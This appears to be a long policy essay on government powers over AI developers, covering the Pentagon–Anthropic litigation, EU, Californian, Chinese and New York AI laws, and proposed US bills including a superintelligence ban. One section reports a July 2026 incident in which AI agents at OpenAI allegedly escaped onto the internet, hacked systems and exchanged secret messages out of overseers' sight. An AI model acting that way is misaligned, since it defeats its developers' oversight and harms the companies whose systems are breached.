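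Tabarrok's argument has a large gap, though. He infers that antidotes exist by assuming that a civilisation with every possible technology would be safe, and nobody knows whether that is true. Nuclear weapons still have no antidote after 80 years. Faster research would also do little to speed up making and delivering a vaccine. Tabarrok accepts that moderately more policing of the riskiest technologies might help, so he mainly objects to the Panopticon.

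Restrictions also take away liberty as soon as they take effect, even if the officials are honest and the government remains democratic. A biologist, for example, may have to abandon a harmless line of work.

### Mistakes, capture and mission creep

When a company wrongly rejects a good idea, its competitors can still try it, but when a national regulator does, nobody in the country may. Adam Thierer, a long-standing critic of technology regulation, makes a similar point in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company, and to reports that senior Trump administration officials had discussed acquiring shares or a portion of the profits. Thierer argues that public ownership would require officials to decide which firms and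 technical solutions deserved support, whereas competition reveals this through trial and error. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

Public ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because a government that owned half of an AI company would profit from projects it might need to stop to prevent a catastrophe. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it was supposed to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. Critics complained that it was too lenient, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

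Even a regulator that owns nothing may come to serve the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. For example, a licence that costs $20 million a year to obtain and keep would take 0.2% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue but 40% from a rival with $50 million, so the larger company might welcome the rule.

Still, some rules that the leading companies favour may be good. Schelling's hockey players wanted compulsory helmets for an honest reason. A rule is better judged by whether it would restrain the companies' own most dangerous work than by whether they support it. A limit on training compute affects the largest developers first, while a heavy paperwork requirement for everyone mostly protects them.

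Powers also spread to new uses. In 2008 Poole council, in southern England, admitted that it had followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular school. It had used a surveillance law better known as a tool against terrorism and serious crime. A tribunal later ruled that this was unlawful, and councils now need a magistrate's approval for such surveillance. This kind of spread is hard to rule out in advance because each new use can look like a small step from the previous one.

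### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested how officials use power over an AI company. The US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the main facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department told the company to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

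On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category Congress had created to protect military systems from sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Hegseth then designated the company a risk under two laws.

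The Department argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. An internal memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if the supplier of a critical technology keeps control over lawful uses of it. Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. It had also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

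Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo. Uncontradicted evidence from Anthropic showed that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that the Department was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

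By contrast, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the prospect of an "overly constrained" model shutting down during a military operation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling even though Congress had explained which threats it meant.

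On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of November, Lin had blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic under the law the appeals court had considered.

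Choosing another supplier would have been ordinary bargaining. The order to contractors was much closer to coercion, since it threatened Anthropic's trade with private firms on matters unrelated to defence. Officials were also demanding that a developer remove limits it considered necessary for safety, whereas people who want the state to have power over AI developers usually imagine officials demanding more caution. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers free expression.

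The Department's supporters still have a point about accountability. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and a different company might refuse to let the military use its software for something most voters would support. Congress could settle much of the argument by passing laws on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which would clarify what "all lawful uses" means.

### How bad would tyranny have to be?

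A simple calculation can show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.20%. A strict regime would cut it to 0.05%, but would add a 0.10% yearly chance of permanent tyranny. If C is how bad the catastrophe would be and T is how bad the tyranny would be, the regime is worth having only if

(0.20% − 0.05%) × C > 0.10% × T

which means that T must be less than 1.5 times C. The figures are illustrative, and no one can measure the real ones well. Over a century, they imply an 18% chance of catastrophe without the regime. With it, there is a 14% chance that one disaster or the other happens, and about two-thirds of that is the chance of tyranny.

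The result is very sensitive to the risk of tyranny, which is the hardest number to estimate.

| Yearly chance of tyranny that the regime adds | The regime is worth having if tyranny is less than |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 15 times as bad as the catastrophe |
| 0.03% | 5 times as bad |
| 0.10% | 1.5 times as bad |
| 0.30% | half as bad |

Caplan's 25% risk for a world with a single government is about 0.03% a year if spread evenly over his thousand years. So even his figure for the most dangerous case would make the regime look better than the original example does.

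The answer also depends on which catastrophe the regime prevents. If a pandemic killed a billion people and civilisation recovered within a few decades, a tyranny that oppressed everyone forever would surely be more than 1.5 times as bad, so the regime in the original example would fail the test. If the catastrophe is extinction, the comparison is much harder. Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, but most people who lived under Stalin presumably preferred living to dying.

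The sum leaves out two things. First, the regime does harm even if no tyrant ever appears, for example by delaying medicines and reducing privacy. If a year of this harm is as bad as a 0.05% chance of the catastrophe, the break-even point falls from 1.5 to 1. Second, a catastrophe may itself lead to tyranny. If one in five catastrophes led to permanent tyranny, the yearly chance of tyranny would be 0.04% without the regime and 0.11% with it. The regime would then add only 0.07 percentage points, and the break-even point would rise to about 2.1.

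The break-even point also depends on how the regime is designed. Safeguards that halved the added risk of tyranny, from 0.10% to 0.05%, would double the break-even point to 3, as long as they didn't make the regime worse at preventing catastrophes.

### Which safeguards have worked?

Courts have a mixed record at checking state power, and they tend to be weakest when officials invoke war. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, a policy that put about 120,000 people in camps. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it heard the case. The court reasoned that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than the military's needs during a war, as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

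Judges can review the use of coercive power better when a law sets conditions they can check. One of the laws that Hegseth used requires a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Lin could see that the government's papers discussed no such measures. If the law had let the secretary act against any company he considered dangerous, she would have had much less to examine. But her judgment came six months after the president's order, and a small company might not survive that long.

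Expiry dates work if renewing a power takes a real debate. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire in 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent, but a remaining deadline forced another vote in 2015. Edward Snowden had revealed two years earlier that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended the bulk collection. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act lapsed on schedule in 2022. Japan, by contrast, has renewed its surveillance of Aum Shinrikyo at every deadline.

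The law behind that surveillance is better evidence for narrow mandates. It requires a past mass murder or attempt, and in more than 25 years the state has used it only against Aum and its successors. The International Atomic Energy Agency has checked nuclear material for half a century without becoming a world police force. Its inspectors account for a defined list of materials, which leaves them little scope to investigate anything else, whereas a mandate to prevent "catastrophic technology" would have no such limit.

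Dividing a power among several people has worked well against rogue individuals. American rules require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, so a single disturbed officer can't set one off. The president, however, can order a launch alone. Dividing power also makes it easier to block necessary action, such as the short-notice inspections in MIRI's draft treaty.

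Monitoring is less threatening if it reveals only breaches of the rules. The sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests comes fairly close, and it has detected all six of North Korea's. Inspecting warheads is more difficult because their design is secret. From 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment that would measure a sealed container and show only a green or red light, depending on whether it held the declared plutonium. They built prototypes but never put them into regular use. A chip that reported forbidden training runs and concealed everything else would be attractive for the same reason, but it has no track record yet.

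The people who conduct surveillance also need oversight. In the 1970s a Senate committee exposed years of FBI spying on Martin Luther King and other activists, and in 1978 Congress responded by creating a special court to approve wiretaps for intelligence purposes. That court usually hears only the government's side, in secret. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor a former campaign adviser. The court had approved all of those applications. Independent investigators with access to the files seem to find abuses, but often years too late to help the victims.

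The citizens' panels that Cremer and Kemp recommend might reject an oppressive policy before it began. Cremer and Kemp expect ordinary people to be cautious about extreme measures, but that is more plausible in quiet times than after an attack, when Bostrom expects the public to support even mass detention. It would be wiser to hold the debate and write limits on coercion into law before people are frightened.

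If Caplan is right, the most valuable safeguard is the survival of many independent countries, because people can compare their government with others and sometimes escape from it. This counts against a regime to control weapons that anyone could make at home, which would have to enforce its rules inside every country. A treaty on a chokepoint would be much less intrusive, because governments could let inspectors into chip factories and enrichment plants and still keep their own police, courts and elections.

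## What powers over AI developers do states hold or propose?

The AI laws that governments had passed by December 2026 mostly require developers to explain what they are building and how they keep it safe. The European Union and China can also order a model off the market. Placing inspectors in chip factories is still only a proposal. Some American politicians want to imprison people who build superintelligence.

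### Laws already passed

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives officials broad powers over general-purpose AI models. It presumes that any such model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test that model for dangers, reduce any it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and examine the model if the documents leave doubts. If the examination raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to make the model safer. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

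These powers mostly begin when a company puts a model on the European market. The Commission has much less power over models that a developer uses only internally, which are the kind that worried the employees who spoke to Mills.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers some internal use of AI models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The Act sets a low threshold for a catastrophe, which is one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation,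 which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes, and no official can use the Act to stop a release.

New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had that rule removed as a condition of signing the bill.

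The federal government has relied on executive orders, which a new president can revoke. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't create a crime or a licensing requirement unless a statute supports it. A president who wanted to stop a model would therefore have to use powers that Congress granted for other purposes, as Hegseth did with laws meant to prevent sabotage.

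China comes closest to a licensing system. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. In practice, it can't launch a chatbot until the regulator has accepted the filing. Officials can ask where the training data came from and suspend a service that breaks the rules.

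The Chinese assessment is largely about what a model says. Under the official standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should not answer. The Measures also exempt research that the public can't use, so they would not stop a Chinese laboratory from training a dangerous model without releasing it.

### The July 2026 incident

The escape of AI agents at OpenAI in July 2026 is a useful test of these laws, although published accounts of it differ. The plaintiffs in San Francisco allege that hundreds of agents reached the open internet and that OpenAI noticed only days later. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cite the incident in support of their bill to ban superintelligence, but they describe a larger breach. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000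 agents worked out how to get online and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages, including "We should obey collective", and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

Both accounts come from people who want the work stopped. Both could be accurate if, for example, only some of the agents that exchanged messages went on to hack anyone. Sanders's office says OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped control and hacked other companies' systems. If so, the dispute is more about the scale and length of the July incident than about whether it happened.

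California law gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A model's escape that injures nobody counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Secret messages between agents might meet that test, but a company's lawyers could plausibly argue they don't.

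These deadlines also start only when the company discovers the incident. If OpenAI noticed nothing for almost two weeks, officials would have learned of the incident no sooner under even a one-hour deadline. A duty to monitor agents would have helped more. Neither California's law nor New York's would have let officials halt OpenAI's work while they investigated.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

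On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Casar introduced S. 5493, a bill to ban superintelligence. It would also forbid systems with certain warning signs, and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

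The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published on 3 September, included systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

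The change matters because it could determine whether a model already on the market would be illegal. On 3 September OpenAI also released its Astra model, and Greg Brockman said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a human across most tasks. If it does, Astra would have been illegal under the summary's definition on the day it was released. The later definition sets a higher bar, but a court would still have to decide how to count domains, since a model might prove theorems better than any mathematician and still misread a simple picture.

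The bill's ban on precursors to superintelligence is broader than its ban on superintelligence itself. Del Schlangen, who quotes the bill in Reason, writes that it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds systems' ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of these traits. Unlike the European law, the ban would clearly cover a model that never left the company.

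The pause would start immediately and apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24, would fall below that threshold. Once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release. A president could prolong the pause for years by declining to fill the department's posts, whether out of hostility to the department or a wish to stop AI for good.

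A company that broke the rules would be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison. The penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which the sponsors describe as similar, are harsher. Under the current Atomic Energy Act, anyone who makes or acquires an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years and possibly life. Twenty years is the maximum for a different crime, helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme. Wilfully running an unlicensed reactor normally carries up to ten years. Training a forbidden model in order to sell software seems closer to running an unlicensed reactor than to making a bomb.

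### Would it outlaw the AI people already use?

Schlangen argues that it would, citing the sponsors' own announcement of the bill. In it, they wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of forbidden traits. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

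Sanders and Casar may well want to cover existing models, since they think the companies are already losing control of them. But Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". The general-purpose models that help medical researchers can often also write code and find security flaws, so banning every system with those abilities would probably block much of the medical use too.

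The ban on possession makes this worse, because people can run capable models at home on a gaming chip. If one of those models can hack into computers, a student with a copy on a laptop might be committing a crime.

A court might refuse to enforce part of the definition. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing rule about conduct that presents "a serious potential risk of physical injury" because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how dangerous it was. Judges would similarly have to guess about a technology that nobody has built to decide whether a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence. The six named traits are more definite and might survive on their own.

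### Prison for recklessness

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people are usually reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An optimist who sincerely saw no danger might therefore go free, while a competitor who saw it and carried on would be guilty. That distinction is reasonable, and many people would think the competitor deserves punishment.

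A recklessness rule would discourage honest reporting. Anthropic has published a sabotage report in which it acknowledges a small risk, and a prosecutor could use that report to show that the company knew of the danger. A company that never investigated would have left no such evidence. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting developers who report their findings promptly and follow the regulator's instructions.

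The sentence is also severe. The federal maximum for involuntary manslaughter is eight years, so someone who recklessly built a forbidden model that hurt nobody could serve longer than someone who recklessly killed a person. The sponsors could reply that manslaughter usually has one victim, while a superintelligence might kill everyone. That reply justifies long sentences for building superintelligence better than it justifies them for possessing a model with one suspicious trait.

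### Speech and fair procedure

The First Amendment would probably limit controls on knowledge more than controls on machines. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that it protects computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Courts have not settled whether it also protects the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Even if it does, a state that forbids a company to run a huge training job is mainly regulating what the company does, and the *Progressive* case shows how much harder it is to stop people from publishing.

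Disclosure laws are open to free-speech challenges because they force companies to speak. In 2024 another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderated content. AI developers could bring a similar challenge against the state's AI law, although a required report on product safety is probably easier to defend than one on political content.

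Due process worries me more than speech. The new department's head would sit in the cabinet and serve at the president's pleasure. A secretary who controlled every company's charter could, just by delaying an approval, apply the kind of pressure that Hegseth put on Anthropic. The owner should at least get written reasons and a hearing before the government dissolves a company or destroys a model. Lin's ruling suggests that courts would insist on some of this even if Congress didn't require it.

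### Falling behind China

Trump objects that AI is a race. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", Roll Call reports. Some people in the industry also oppose a compulsory US pause without an international agreement.

The timing supports them, since Scher and colleagues estimate that America leads China by only about six months. In July 2010 Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which opened a year later. A whole department would probably take at least as long, so the pause might well outlast the American lead.

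As a partial answer, Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the government to seek agreements banning superintelligence everywhere and to use export controls against countries that tried to build it. Sanders also urged Trump to negotiate limits with Chinese President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. But the pause would begin before anyone had signed an agreement. Starting it only when China accepted the same terms would suit competitors much better, but it would let Beijing decide whether the pause ever began.

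Casar's reply about voluntary limits is stronger. He said that leaving companies to act on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry", and in the September announcement he called AI "less regulated than the average food truck". Some of the people the bill would restrain agree with him. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes supporters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who said "we shouldn't be playing such games".

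Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless somebody reintroduces it. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI that then designs its successor. He hopes some Republicans will support it. He would have to define recursive self-improvement first, because S. 5493 uses the term once without defining it.

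### Narrower proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already proposed compulsory testing in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Their bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar figure. A developer that released such a model without joining the programme would owe at least $1 million a day. A violation lasting a year would cost at least $365 million, which a large company could probably afford.

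The tests would look for more than weapons, since the incidents the bill covers include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", according to Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to legislation. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. The options to be studied include "potential nationalization", according to Congress.wiki. The bill could therefore lead to state ownership, although Congress would have to vote again first.

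The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is much less coercive. Common Dreams reports that it would direct the federal standards agency to publish guidelines on deploying AI agents safely, but companies could ignore them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

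In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for the government to have power to block dangerous deployments. Anthropic later circulated a bill in Congress that would make such a power hard to use. Under the confidential draft, which Politico published on 16 October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws and would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates complained that it was weaker than legislation already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

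In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel has proposed a ban as well. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. More than 70 lawmakers signed a letter supporting action, but the government refused. Bills from backbench MPs seldom become law without the government's help, so the ban probably won't pass for now. The government's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but it depends on the companies to give it access.

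### Who has to prove the danger?

The same evidence can stop a model under one of these proposals and be useless under another. Suppose that one new model in 100 is truly dangerous, and that a test detects 90% of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is then

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8%

A department that could refuse approval after one failed test would stop nine in ten dangerous models, but also eleven safe ones for each dangerous one. A judge who had to find that a model was more likely dangerous than safe would let every model that failed the test through, because each would have only a one in twelve chance of being dangerous. Failing a second independent test would raise that chance to 45%, still too low for the judge to stop the model, and failing a third would raise it to 88%. But only 73% of dangerous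 models would fail all three, and real tests often share blind spots, so a third failure might add little evidence.

Much therefore depends on how a court would read "imminent catastrophic risk". The government would rarely win if the phrase means that a catastrophe must be likely, but a court could act on a single test if an 8% chance is enough. Judge Warren stopped *The Progressive* from publishing its article without estimating any probability, so he would probably have needed even less evidence.

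| | Trigger | Burden of proof | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU law, in force | Mainly models on the market trained with over 10^25 operations | The Commission needs serious grounds for concern to withdraw a model | The Commission, subject to EU courts | Restriction or withdrawal, and fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, a listed trait, or 10^25 operations | The developer must win approval, and prosecutors must prove at least recklessness | The new department, and courts in criminal cases | Dissolution, and up to 20 years in prison |
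| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Release of a model trained with over 10^26 operations | The developer must join federal tests | The energy secretary runs the tests | At least $1 million a day |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent catastrophic risk | The government must convince a court | A court | An order blocking the model |

### Two bills under the five tests

A measure passes the five public health tests if it is effective, necessary, no harsher than needed, proportionate and publicly justifiable. The Sanders–Casar bill and Anthropic's draft have different weaknesses under these tests.

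The Sanders–Casar bill would be effective against American developers, because few large companies would risk dissolution. It would do little about foreign developers until other countries agreed to it. The power to block deployments in Anthropic's draft would come too late if a model did damage before its release, and the agents in the July incident got out of an environment inside OpenAI. The government would also need good evidence quickly, and would often have to get it from the company it wanted to stop.

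The sponsors argue that their proposal is necessary because Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken no meaningful steps to back up their pledges to stop or pause. That is a good argument against relying on promises, but it doesn't show that compulsory testing and licensing would fail, since the federal government has never tried either on advanced AI. Anthropic's draft meets the necessity test more easily, because a court would step in only when disaster seemed close.

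The draft is also the less restrictive of the two. Sanders and Casar could achieve most of their aims without punishing possession or treating a single trait as proof of danger. They could also let companies keep training models under supervision while the department hired its staff, though supporters of a pause would answer that the department would not yet have anyone to supervise them.

The pause is more proportionate than its critics admit. Even if a one-year pause cost $100 billion and removed only a hundredth of the 5% risk that the median machine learning researcher estimated, it would easily pass the earlier cost-benefit test. The prison sentences are harder to defend, for the reasons already given. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, may be too lenient. If a court required proof that catastrophe was likely, a company could go ahead despite an 8% chance of one, which no benefit to the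 company could outweigh.

Anthropic's draft does better on public justification because officials would have to explain themselves to a judge, though they might ask to present evidence about weapons in secret. The Sanders–Casar bill would set its rules in advance, but developers can't follow a rule about what "could lead to" superintelligence unless the department defines that phrase. The bill would be much easier to defend if it let the department suspend a project for a few months after a single failed test, with written reasons and a quick appeal, and limited prison sentences to people who knowingly defied the order.
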